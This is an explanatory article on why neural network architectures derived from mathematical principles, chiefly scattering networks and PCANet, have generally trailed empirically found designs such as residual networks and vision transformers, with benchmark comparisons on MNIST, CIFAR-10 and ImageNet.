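# Why neural architectures derived from first principles have usually trailed those found by trial and error

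## What is a first-principles architecture, and what is it compared with?

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its architecture is the layout of those steps and the connections between them. Its weights are the numbers inside the steps, which usually come from training on examples. In a first-principles architecture, or derived design, the operations and sometimes the weights follow from a stated principle. One such principle is that a slight distortion of an image should only slightly change the network's internal description of it. Derived designs are compared with empirical designs, which researchers kept because they scored well in experiments, whatever idea first suggested them. Most well-known derived designs are for recognising images. They tended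 to do well on small images but to fall behind empirical designs on larger ones.

### Layers, weights and training

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the non-linear function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a chain of weighted sums is itself only a weighted sum.

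Training usually relies on backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error in the final output to calculate how a small change in each weight would change that error. Training then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process over many examples. Adjusting all the weights together in this way is called end-to-end training. Layer-by-layer construction instead fixes each layer's weights in turn, without using the error in the final output.

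A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner will respond to one anywhere. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes convolutional networks as using "translated replicas of learned feature detectors". When an object moves across the picture, the filter's response moves with it. This property is called equivariance, which means that the output changes in a way that matches the change in the input. Invariance means that the output stays the same when the input changes. The label "cat" should be invariant to the cat's position, and convolutional networks get closer to that by pooling, which replaces the responses in a small region with their average or maximum.

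An attention layer works on a set of tokens, vectors that each represent a piece of the input, such as a word or a patch of an image. For each token, the layer calculates a score against every token in the set, turns the scores into fractions that sum to one, and uses those fractions to mix information from all the tokens into the one it is updating. The fractions depend on the input, whereas a convolution combines neighbouring pixels in the same proportions whatever the picture shows. A transformer alternates attention layers with small ordinary layers that process each token separately.

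Convolution also has two assumptions about images built in before training: nearby pixels are related, and a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Attention has much weaker built-in assumptions about images.

### The residual network and the vision transformer

Researchers usually compare a new architecture with two empirical designs, which serve as baselines. The older is the residual network, or ResNet. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to address a puzzling experimental result. A plain network of 56 layers made more errors than one of 20 layers, even on the images used to train it. Overfitting could not be the cause, because an overfitted network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. Copying the shallower network and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged would have given a deep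 network that was just as accurate, but training did not find one that good.

Their remedy was a shortcut around every few layers. If x is the input to a block of layers and F(x) is what the block computes, the output becomes

y = F(x) + x

A block that should leave its input unchanged now only has to push F(x) towards zero, which He and colleagues supposed would be easier to learn. They compared networks with shortcuts to plain networks without them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54%, but lowered the error of the network with shortcuts from 27.88% to 25.03%. This kind of experiment, called an ablation, removes or changes one component to measure its contribution. A combination of residual networks won the ImageNet classification contest in 2015, although He and colleagues left for future study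 the question of why deep plain networks train so badly.

Five years later, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They changed the standard language transformer as little as they could, cutting each image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and treating the patches as words. When they trained it on ImageNet alone without strong measures against overfitting, it was a few percentage points less accurate than residual networks of similar size. After training on collections of 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks, and the largest version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias" (inductive bias means built-in assumptions).

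Researchers still use both lines as baselines. *On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks* (Cooper, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) compares several thousand new architectures with a residual network and a later relative of the vision transformer.

### Three collections of images

Most of the results for derived designs come from three datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels | Classes | Training images | Test images |
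|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects and animals, colour | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet (contest version) | Photographs, colour | Varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 1.28 million | 100,000, plus 50,000 for validation |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky's description of the collection he made with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. ImageNet became the standard test through an annual contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the contest drew entries from more than fifty institutions. ImageNet results are given as top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, or top-5 error, the share for which the right label is missing from its five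 best guesses. The ResNet percentages above are top-1 errors.

The step from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet is much larger than the step from MNIST to CIFAR-10. A 224 by 224 pixel colour crop of an ImageNet image contains 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The content is also harder. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) notes that objects in ImageNet can be partly hidden, cut off or small in the frame, more so than in earlier collections. MNIST leaves little room for improvement. The ordinary convolutional network that Sabour and colleagues used as a baseline got only 0.39% of the test digits wrong, about 39 out of 10,000.

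### The complaint about trial and error

Several of the researchers who derived architectures from principles were motivated by dissatisfaction with how mainstream architectures are chosen. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) observes that people mostly chose the number of layers and the filters by numerical experiment. *PCANet* (Chan, Jia and colleagues, 2014) says that training a useful network depended on expertise in tuning and "some ad hoc tricks". *ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest criticism. It attributes mainstream architectures to "years of trial and error" and argues that deep learning should be a science rather than an "alchemy". It describes neural architecture search, in which a program automatically tries large numbers of layouts, as an extreme form of the same habit.

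The complaint has persisted through several generations of networks. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) made it about the transformer, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) still calls the dominant method "largely inductive and trial-and-error". It comes from a fairly small circle, though. Yi Ma co-wrote the textbook and the PCANet, ReduNet and 2023 transformer papers.

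The practical worry behind first-principles design is that nobody can predict how an empirically designed network will behave. Chan, Yu and colleagues point out that popular networks are not invariant to common image deformations, and that guarantees about them are hard to prove. They propose what they call a "white-box" network, in which every operation has a stated mathematical purpose.

The complaint seems fair as a description of how the field selects architectures, but less fair if it suggests blind guessing. Kaiming He and colleagues reasoned about what a deeper network ought to be able to do, proposed shortcut connections on that basis, and tested them against a matched control. They did not have a theory from which the shortcuts could be derived.

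### How much does the principle decide?

Derivation is a matter of degree, and the derived designs differ in how much they leave to training.

Scattering networks leave the least to trial and error. They start from a principle in signal processing, that the description of an image should not change when the image shifts and should change only a little when the image bends. The filters are wavelets, small wave-shaped patterns that Bruna and Mallat specify in advance, and only the classifier at the end learns from data. Even the non-linear function is derived. If it must respect deformations, preserve the size of a signal and never enlarge the difference between two signals, it has to be the modulus (the absolute value of a complex number), up to a constant factor that Bruna and Mallat set to one.

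PCANet and ReduNet get their weights from data by a prescribed calculation. PCANet uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few patterns that can rebuild a set of image patches with the least error. Those patterns become its filters. ReduNet's principle comes from data compression and uses the coding rate, an estimate of the bits needed to store a set of vectors to a given precision. The network should make the coding rate of all the data together large compared with the coding rate within each class. Each step of an algorithm for doing this becomes one layer, a technique known as unrolling, and the weights are calculated layer by layer from the labelled training data. Backpropagation can refine them afterwards but is optional.

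Yu and colleagues introduced CRATE, the transformer-like successor to ReduNet. The principle behind CRATE determines its operations but not its weights, which come from end-to-end training, as in any other transformer. This principle combines ReduNet's compression goal with a preference for sparse descriptions, those with few non-zero numbers, and unrolling it gives layers that resemble attention.

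Capsule networks are among the architectures most loosely derived from a principle. Their principle comes from a theory of vision in which recognising an object means assigning parts to wholes. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge "many possible ways to implement the general idea of capsules" and set out to show that one of them works, with weights learned by backpropagation.

Every one of these designs includes choices that do not follow from its principle. Yu and colleagues describe their optimisation scheme as "arguably the most basic" of many that would serve the same goal. PCANet uses eight filters per stage because a common setting of an older family of filters had eight orientations, and it stops at two stages because more did not necessarily help. The PCANet paper describes its study as "entirely empirical".

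The convolutional network is the hardest case to classify. Its forerunner, Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, imitated what physiologists had found in the visual cortex of cats. Convolution, the network's central operation, also has a mathematical justification, since sharing one filter across all positions makes a layer equivariant to shifts. Convolution can even be derived. When Chan, Yu and colleagues require ReduNet's classification to be strictly unaffected by shifts, its linear operations become convolutions. But most of the convolutional network's other features, including the depth, the filter sizes and the choice of non-linear function, came from experiment. Kaiming He and colleagues, for example, took the idea of using mostly 3 × 3 filters from VGG, an earlier network that had performed well.

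By the definition above, the convolutional network is an empirical design with a derivable core. This classification affects the comparison, because anyone who counts convolution as a derived idea has to credit derivation with the component that dominated image recognition until about 2020. A justification found after the design is weaker evidence for derivation. For example, Buchanan and colleagues interpret residual networks, convolutional networks and transformers as unrolled compression algorithms, but engineers had found all of these designs without that theory.

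### What a fair comparison needs

To show that one architecture is better than another, an experiment has to keep everything else equal, above all the data, computation and tuning effort. Kaiming He and colleagues came close when they compared plain and residual networks with the same depth, width and number of weights, and practically the same amount of computation. The shortcut is therefore the natural explanation for the difference. Comparisons between a derived design and a mainstream one are rarely as well controlled.

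Changing only the training data can shift a result by more than the improvements many papers claim. The same version of the vision transformer reached 87.76% on ImageNet after pretraining on 303 million images and 85.30% after pretraining on 14 million. The larger dataset belonged to Google, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment.

Computation is an awkward basis for comparison because networks matched on it can still differ in other measures of size, such as the number of weights. Sabour and colleagues kept the amount of computation in their MNIST baseline as close as possible to that of the capsule network, but the baseline had 35.4 million weights and the capsule network had 8.2 million. For a scattering network, whose filters need no training, it is unclear what an equal training budget would mean.

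Tuning is the hardest of the three to equalise, and papers seldom report how much each network received. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that the training schedule, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), as well as the architecture, can affect how efficiently a network trains. Many people have spent years improving these settings for established designs. The longer CRATE paper, also called *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), says that CRATE uses "arguably the most basic choices", while its competitor was a heavily engineered transformer. The comparison therefore probably understates what the derived design could do. The bias can also favour the derived design, since researchers have reason to tune their own network more carefully than the baseline.

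Cooper and colleagues trained all 3,028 of their randomly generated architectures with the same recipe. No design got special treatment, but the recipe may still have suited some better than others. Tuning the settings separately for each design at full scale would be more thorough, but few groups can pay for that. Pretraining the largest vision transformer of 2020 just once took the equivalent of one core of Google's specialised chips running for about 2,500 days. The convolutional network that Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared it with took about 9,900.

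## How do scattering networks work, and where did they fall behind?

A scattering network passes an image through its fixed wavelets, usually twice, and averages the results. Only the classifier is learned, so this is the clearest test among the derived designs of how far a principle can go without training. In 2012 a scattering network made fewer errors on handwritten digits than a trained convolutional network. By 2014 scattering was almost ten percentage points behind trained networks on CIFAR-10, and the gap on ImageNet was wider. Researchers then added learned parts a few at a time, and their experiments show fairly precisely which parts could stay fixed.

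### What the features should ignore

In *Group Invariant Scattering*, Mallat (2011) wanted a description of a picture that stays the same when the picture is shifted, changes only slightly when it is slightly bent, and never amplifies other small disturbances, such as noise. The description also had to keep fine detail, because otherwise the picture's average brightness would meet the other conditions.

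A network should not ignore deformations entirely, because large deformations can change an image's class. Bruna and Mallat give the example of a handwritten 1, which becomes a 7 if it bends far enough.

To make "slightly" precise, let τ(u) be the distance and direction by which the point u moves. If τ is the same at every point, the image has only shifted. The gradient ∇τ, the rate at which the displacement changes from one point to the next, measures bending. A stretch of 1% has a gradient of 0.01 everywhere, although points far from the centre may move a long way.

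### Why the Fourier transform is not enough

The textbook way to remove the effect of shifts is to use the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of regular waves. Each wave has a frequency, a strength and a phase, which records where its crests fall. Shifting the signal changes only the phases, so the strengths, called the Fourier modulus, stay the same.

The trouble comes at high frequencies. Stretching a picture by 1% changes every frequency in it by about 1%. A wave with 10 cycles across the image moves by a tenth of a cycle, which hardly matters, but a wave with 200 cycles moves by two whole cycles. Its strength now appears under a different frequency, and a comparison of the two descriptions finds little in common. For a short packet of waves x at frequency ξ, Mallat calculated that a stretch by a fraction s changes the Fourier modulus by roughly

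s · |ξ| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the signal. Since ξ can be as large as one likes, no fixed constant limits the damage from a small stretch. The Fourier modulus also throws away too much. Bruna and Mallat point out that a single sharp spike and a wave of steadily rising frequency have the same one.

### Wavelets, modulus, averaging, and again

Scattering networks mostly use the Morlet wavelet, a regular wave inside a bell-shaped envelope, adjusted so that its values average to zero. Enlarging and rotating this wavelet produces all the filters. Small wavelets respond to wide bands of high frequencies and large ones to narrow bands of low frequencies, so the width of the band grows in proportion to the frequency. Stretching the input by 1% therefore shifts the frequency of any wave by only a small fraction of its band's width, and the filter's response barely changes.

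The network slides each wavelet across the image, as a convolutional layer does. The result is stable under deformation but still shifts when the image shifts. Averaging it over all positions would remove the dependence on position, but the average would always be zero because the wavelet itself averages to zero. Mallat notes that the same happens with any other linear operation that is unaffected by shifts. The network therefore needs a non-linear step between the convolution and the averaging.

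The network then takes the modulus of each wavelet response. The Morlet wavelet is complex-valued, so each response has a size and a phase, and the modulus keeps only the size. The result is a smooth map of how strongly the image oscillates at the wavelet's scale and orientation around each point. Unlike the raw response, this map has a nonzero average. The network averages it over a window about 2^J pixels wide, which makes the result nearly insensitive to shifts much smaller than the window.

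Averaging blurs away the finer variations in the map, and the network recovers them by running the wavelets again, this time on the map itself. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ are two wavelets, φ is the averaging window and ⋆ stands for convolution, the network computes

order 0: x ⋆ φ

order 1: |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ

order 2: ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

Similarly, two musical notes of nearly the same pitch produce a slow beat at the difference between their frequencies. If both notes fall within the band of one wavelet, the first order measures how loud they are together, and the second order detects the beat.

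The process could continue indefinitely, but later orders contain little energy. The modulus moves the signal's energy towards lower frequencies, where the averaging window collects it. Bruna and Mallat measured the energy in each order on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. With a window of 8 pixels, order 0 held 76.29% of the energy, order 1 held 21.92%, order 2 held 1.54% and order 3 held only 0.02%. They therefore stopped at two orders, as did most later work.

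The same shift towards lower frequencies keeps the number of channels down, because the second wavelet only has to be larger than the first. With J scales and L orientations there are JL first-order channels. There are J(J−1)/2 ways to choose a smaller and a larger scale, and L² ways to choose the two orientations, so the total is

1 + JL + L²J(J−1)/2

With J = 3 and L = 8, this gives 1 + 24 + 192 = 217 channels for each colour, or 651 for a colour image. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image becomes a 28 by 28 grid with 651 numbers at each position, which in total is more than three times as many numbers as in the original. Scattering rearranges the image so that shifts and small bends matter less, and leaves the classifier to discard most of the unneeded information.

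### The stability theorem

Mallat proved that this construction has the stability he set out to achieve. Write S(x) for all the scattering numbers of an image x, and x_τ for the image after a deformation τ whose gradient is nowhere larger than ½. For images of limited extent,

‖S(x_τ) − S(x)‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · (2^(−J) max|τ| + max|∇τ| + max|Hτ|)

Here m is the number of orders, counting order 0, and C is a constant independent of the image and deformation. The first term in the bracket measures the remaining effect of a plain shift and halves each time the averaging window doubles in width. The second is the amount of stretching. The third, in which Hτ is the second derivative of the displacement, reflects how abruptly the stretching varies and is negligible for smooth deformations. Once the window is wide enough to absorb the shift, the description changes at most in proportion to the bending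 of the image. Mallat also showed that a uniform stretch changes the description by an amount of this order.

The theorem establishes that a constant C exists but doesn't give its value, so an engineer can't use it to predict how much a particular photograph's description will change. More importantly, it limits how far apart the descriptions of two versions of the same object can be, but it doesn't prevent two different objects from having nearly the same description. The principle also leads to designs other than scattering. *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) proves a bound of the same kind, without the third term, for features that record the strongest match between an image and a template over all positions.

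### Success on digits and textures

Handwritten digits suit the theory well, since one person's three is roughly a shifted and bent version of another's. Bruna and Mallat tried two classifiers on the scattering features. The simpler one describes each class by its average features and the few directions in which the class varies most, then assigns a new image to the class that fits it best. The other is a support vector machine, a standard classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes.

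With all 60,000 MNIST training images, the support vector machine on scattering features got 0.43% of the test digits wrong and a trained convolutional network got 0.53% wrong, a difference of ten digits in 10,000. The simpler classifier on the same features got 0.70% wrong, so the choice of classifier mattered more than the choice between scattering and learned filters. Scattering's advantage was much clearer with little data. With 300 training images, scattering with the simpler classifier had an error rate of 4.7%, compared with 7.18% for the convolutional network. On randomly rotated digits, with 12,000 training images, the error rates were 4.4% and 8.8%.

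Scattering networks also did well on CUReT, a collection of photographs of 61 materials under different lighting and viewing angles. With 46 training images per material, the error was 0.2%, compared with 1.53% for an earlier method based on a dictionary of small texture patterns. Adding the second order cut the error from 0.5% to 0.2%, because it can distinguish textures whose Fourier strengths are identical. But the test was easy by then, since Fourier strengths alone, with the same simple classifier, gave an error of 1%, already better than the published methods.

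### Trouble with objects

Two photographs of dogs differ in more ways than bending can explain. In *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, Oyallon and Mallat (2014) tested how well a description based on geometry could classify such images. They extended the second round of wavelets to run across orientations as well as positions, so that rotating the image would also change the description in an orderly way. They left the description somewhat sensitive to rotation because objects in photographs usually have a right way up. The table compares their accuracy with the best results they listed from two kinds of learned features.

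| Dataset | Scattering | Features learned without labels | Trained convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3% | 83.1% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.8% | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Caltech-101 | 79.9% | 82.5% | 91.4% |
| Caltech-256 | 43.6% | 50.7% | 70.6% |

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but there are 100 classes with 500 training images each, compared with 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10. Oyallon and Mallat think the trained network's lead is smaller on CIFAR-100 because it has fewer examples of each class to learn from. The Caltech comparison is less even, since those collections are too small to train a deep network and the networks in the last column were first trained on ImageNet.

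Scattering did respectably against features learned without labels, using nearly the same settings for every dataset, but networks trained with labels were far ahead. Adding more geometry seemed unlikely to close the gap. On CIFAR-10, adding the second order raised accuracy from 72.6% to 80.3%, but adding wavelets across orientations brought only another 1.2 points. According to *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013), a third layer of wavelets did not reduce errors on the Caltech collections, and filters from the third layer on probably had to be learned.

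Oyallon and Mallat explained that it is not difficult to build a scattering transform for any known family of transformations, but somebody has to work out which families matter for telling objects apart. Trained networks seemed able to find them. Bruna and Mallat had foreseen the problem in 2012 and suggested keeping wavelets in the first two layers, since learning to ignore shifts was unnecessary, and training the layers above.

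### Adding learned layers

Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017), in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, followed that suggestion on ImageNet. Their first network put three trained layers on top of the scattering transform. Each grid position described a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The trained layers recombined the channels at each position separately, and only the final classifier combined information from different positions. The network's top-1 accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 56.9% for AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

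They also found that the first of the three layers had learned mostly to average over neighbouring orientations, which makes the result less sensitive to small local rotations. Training had therefore produced a geometric operation that a theorist could have specified in advance. They did not explain what the other two layers had learned.

Their second network put a ten-layer residual network on top of the scattering transform. It reached 68.7%, while an ordinary 18-layer residual network trained with the same settings reached 68.9%. The two had similar numbers of weights (12.8 million and 11.7 million), so this is one of the better-controlled comparisons between a derived design and an empirical one. Fixed wavelets could replace the early layers with almost no loss of accuracy, but they didn't improve it. The hybrid did worse on CIFAR-10, with 93.1% against 96.0% for the best residual network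 in the comparison. Oyallon and colleagues had taken their training settings from networks that learn directly from pixels, and they thought better-suited ones would help. Five years later, *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) still described the gap between hybrid and fully trained networks as significant.

Scattering can also save time and memory by shrinking a network's input. *Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform* (2018) dropped the second order and fed ImageNet networks a 28 by 28 grid with 75 channels, about 39% as many numbers as the original image. Accuracy remained competitive.

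A residual network on top of wavelets is as hard to analyse as any other residual network. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) tried to confine the learning to a single step with a clear mathematical meaning. Their baseline, scattering features with only an AlexNet-style classifier on top, reached 42.0% on ImageNet.

They then inserted a learned dictionary of 2,048 patterns. At each position, the network describes the scattering vector β as a combination of a few dictionary patterns, choosing the non-negative amounts α that minimise

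½‖Dα − β‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …)

The columns of the dictionary D are the patterns. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many patterns. Unrolling a 12-step algorithm for this problem gives 12 layers, and end-to-end training adjusts the dictionary, the penalty λ and the classifier together.

Accuracy rose to 59.2%, compared with 56.5% for AlexNet in tests by Zarka and colleagues. With a plain linear classifier, the gain was larger, from 26.1% to 51.6%. Only about 4% of the amounts were above zero, and the reconstruction dropped nearly half of the energy in the scattering vector. Zarka and colleagues interpret the lost energy as clutter, meaning variation within a class that carries little information about the class.

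The algorithm uses the dictionary twice in each step, once to reconstruct the vector and once to correct the amounts. When Zarka and colleagues trained a separate matrix for the correction, accuracy rose to 62.8%, but the layers no longer solved the sparse coding problem. They kept the version they could explain, although its accuracy was 3.6 points lower. Their proof that the 12 steps converge quickly does not cover even this version, because it requires a certain measure of overlap between patterns to be below ½, and in the trained network it was about 60. Their experiments showed that the steps converged quickly anyway.

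*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) applied the idea throughout the network. It used fixed wavelets for all filtering across positions. Between the wavelet steps, it used learned operations across channels and a threshold to suppress small values. This design matched the accuracy of the 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Network | Learned part | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
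|---|---|---|
| Scattering alone | Classifier | 42.0% |
| Scattering with three channel-mixing layers (2017) | Those layers and the classifier | 57.0% |
| Scattering with a sparse dictionary (2019) | Dictionary, a channel-reducing layer and the classifier | 59.2% |
| The same with a free correction matrix (2019) | As above, plus the matrix | 62.8% |
| Scattering with a ten-layer residual network (2017) | All layers after the wavelets | 68.7% |
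| 18-layer residual network | Everything | 68.9% |
| 200-layer residual network | Everything | 78.3% |

Together, these experiments show fairly clearly that scattering networks lacked learned weights for combining channels. Learning those weights was worth about 15 points even when little else changed, whereas the filters that work across positions could stay fixed, at least up to the level of an 18-layer residual network. Mallat's theory covers the fixed filters, which training could also find without much difficulty, but it has little to offer on the learned weights. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* lists the mathematical properties of the operations across channels as a major open question. The hybrids also trailed the best networks of their day. The 200-layer network was almost ten points ahead of them, and by the end of 2020 the largest vision transformer was close to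 twenty points ahead.

### Where scattering still has an advantage

Scattering is most useful when labelled images are scarce. Oyallon and colleagues trained a hybrid and an ordinary wide residual network on small samples of CIFAR-10. With 100 images in total, the hybrid reached 38.9% accuracy and the ordinary network 34.7%. With 500 images, the hybrid reached 54.7% and the ordinary network 46.5%, and with 1,000 the gap narrowed to 62.0% against 60.0%. The ordinary network was ahead when both were trained on the full 50,000 images. On STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, a hybrid reached 76.0% from 1,000 training images. The best earlier network trained only on labelled images had reached 70.1%, using 4,000 further images for tuning.

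None of these networks was pretrained on a larger collection, and pretraining can more than cancel scattering's advantage. The networks that beat scattering by 11.5 points on Caltech-101 used only 30 images per class from that collection, but they had already been trained on ImageNet. Scattering therefore makes most sense for images that are scarce and unlike ordinary photographs, such as close-ups of materials.

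Barisin, Angulo and colleagues (2024), in *Riesz feature representation*, still recommend fixed features of this kind for small datasets, partly because such features need less computation and energy. They also note that a scattering network uses a fixed set of scales, so it copes badly with objects much larger or smaller than those in its training images. The stability theorem does not remove this weakness. Their replacement for the wavelets treats all scales alike and needs a quarter as many features. Its accuracy held steady on digits up to four times the size of those it was trained on.

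Scattering networks also give mathematicians a simplified model of trained networks that they can analyse. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) examines how well the features keep different inputs apart, a question the stability theorem left open. It proves that some scattering networks separate inputs poorly, and that it is easy to construct others that separate them well. How well a network separates inputs depends mainly on how the frequencies its filters cover interact with the non-linear function.

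## How did PCANet compete without backpropagation, and why did it stay with small images?

Like a scattering network, PCANet applies two rounds of filters and then a classifier, but it calculates the filters from the training images, without using labels or backpropagation. In 2014 it set records on several collections of faces and handwritten digits, but it was about 11 percentage points behind the best trained network on CIFAR-10. Larger images were a problem because PCANet's output grows very quickly with the number of filters, stages and pixels. Later researchers found ways around this and built much deeper versions, but none appears to have reached the full ImageNet.

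### From patches to codes

Principal component analysis (PCA) treats image patches as vectors and finds the few perpendicular directions in which they vary most, so that the patches can be rebuilt from those directions with the least error.

For faces, Chan and colleagues used filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Around every pixel of every training image, PCANet takes a patch of that size, writes it as a list of 25 numbers and subtracts the patch's mean. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell significantly. If X is the matrix whose columns are all these patches, the filters are the columns of the matrix V that minimises

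‖X − VVᵀX‖², subject to VᵀV = I

The condition keeps the filters at right angles to each other and at unit length. Standard software solves this problem directly, with no learning rate to tune. A patch of 25 numbers allows at most 25 such filters, and Chan and colleagues usually kept eight.

Applying the eight filters to an image produces eight filtered images. The second stage collects patches from all of them, subtracts the means again and calculates eight more filters. Applying each new filter to each filtered image produces 64 images. Together, the two sets of filters contain only 400 numbers.

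Everything up to this point is a weighted sum, so a single stage with 64 filters of 9 by 9 pixels could produce the same output. Those filters would contain 5,184 numbers, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the two-stage version is less likely to overfit. The two-stage version beat its single-stage equivalent on six of eight harder variations of MNIST.

The non-linear step comes at the end. PCANet turns each of the 64 images into bits, with 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. At each pixel, the eight bits that share a first-stage filter form a binary number, so the 64 images become eight maps of whole numbers from 0 to 255. Each number encodes a local pattern. For example, 5 means that the first and third filters responded positively and the other six did not.

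PCANet then divides each map into blocks and counts how often each code occurs in each block. These histograms don't record where in the block a code occurred, so small shifts make little difference. The counts go to a linear classifier, except in the face recognition tests, where the system had one labelled photograph per person and chose the closest match.

This procedure is fast. Calculating the filters from about 100,000 face images took half an hour, while a small convolutional network took six hours to train. It also needs few images, because PCA depends only on how pairs of pixels in a patch vary together, and a single 80 by 60 image supplies 4,800 patches. With filters calculated from just 100 images, PCANet recognised every face in a test of changed lighting. *PixelHop* (2019), which describes a similar network, found that its filters settled after about 1,000 to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images.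 But once the filters have settled, more images can improve only the classifier.

### How the output grows

With L₁ filters in the first stage, L₂ in the second and B blocks, PCANet describes an image with

L₁ × 2^L₂ × B

numbers. Eight filters in each stage give 8 × 256 = 2,048 numbers per block. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, cut into 64 blocks of 8 by 8, therefore becomes 131,072 numbers, 32 times as many as it has pixels.

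At the same block size, a 224 by 224 image has 784 blocks and produces about 1.6 million numbers. A linear classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would then need 1.6 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the 18-layer residual network. Larger blocks would reduce the total but also discard more information about where things are in the image.

Adding filters to the second stage increases the output even more, since each one doubles it. Going from eight filters to sixteen would raise the output from 2,048 to 524,288 counts per block. Most of those counts would be zero, because an 8 by 8 block has only 64 pixels and there are 65,536 possible codes. A third stage of eight filters would multiply the original output by eight. Chan and colleagues identified this growth as the bottleneck that kept PCANet from going deeper.

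On CIFAR-10, PCANet compressed its output. Its 40 first-stage filters produced 10,240 counts per block. Within each of 21 regions of the image, it kept the largest value of each count, then used PCA again to reduce the region to 1,280 numbers. The compressed output still had 26,880 numbers, while the image itself contains 3,072.

Memory constrained PCANet even on tiny images. In *PCANet: An energy perspective* (2016), Wu, Qiu and colleagues studied the network on face images of 32 by 32 pixels. They chose 3 by 3 filters partly so that the intermediate results would fit in an ordinary computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

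### Results in 2014

The table gives error rates. MultiPIE is a collection of face photographs, and the test shown varies lighting, expression and pose together. The scattering result for CIFAR-10 comes from Oyallon and Mallat, and the other figures from Chan and colleagues.

| Test | PCANet | Same network, random filters | Scattering | Best trained network compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.66% | 0.63% | 0.43% | 0.45% |
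| Digits on photographs | 10.95% | 11.65% | 18.40% | 12.25% |
| Digits on random noise | 6.19% | 13.47% | 12.30% | 6.08% |
| CUReT textures | 0.39% | 0.46% | 0.20% | – |
| MultiPIE faces | 33.51% | 57.53% | 85.53% | 81.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.33% | – | 17.7% | 10.41% |

Chan and colleagues thought the methods' results on standard MNIST were too close for the differences to mean much. The variations of MNIST were more informative, and PCANet had the best published result on four of the eight.

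The trained network in that row was a weak baseline, which exaggerates PCANet's lead on faces. Chan and colleagues found no convolutional network that others had applied to the same task, so they trained a two-layer one themselves and acknowledged that more tuning could improve it. The comparison with hand-designed features is more convincing. On Extended Yale B, a set of faces under difficult lighting, PCANet recognised 99.58%, while the better of two versions of a standard texture descriptor recognised 96.13%. With 60% of each face covered, the figures were 86.49% and 70.96%.

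These photographs were taken in laboratories, and the faces were carefully aligned. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs from the web, PCANet was 86.28% accurate at judging whether two pictures showed the same person, while the best comparable single descriptor reached 86.66%. Two convolutional networks published at about the same time did very well there, but they used outside training data and more precise alignment.

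Chan and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 to test PCANet's limits, because its objects vary in position, size, colour and texture and are not aligned. PCANet had an error of 21.33% when it combined filters of two sizes, and 22.86% with one size. Even an older method that simply grouped similar patches into clusters did slightly better, with 20.4%. Chan and colleagues doubted that PCANet, with its simple structure and filters learned without labels, could handle ImageNet.

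### How much the learned filters contributed

On standard MNIST, PCANet did as well with random filters as with PCA filters, and on textures the random filters were only slightly worse. Most of its success on those tests must therefore have come from the rest of the pipeline, especially the bits and histograms. On noisy digits, however, PCA more than halved the error, and on the hardest face test it raised the share of correct answers from 42.47% to 66.49%. PCA probably helped with the noisy digits because random noise spreads evenly over all directions, while the strokes of a digit are concentrated in a few, which PCA picks out.

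Chan and colleagues also tried using labels to choose the filters, through linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate the classes. Accuracy changed little on digits and fell to 46.72% on the hardest face test. Labels may help little with small patches, since a piece of cheek looks much the same on everyone.

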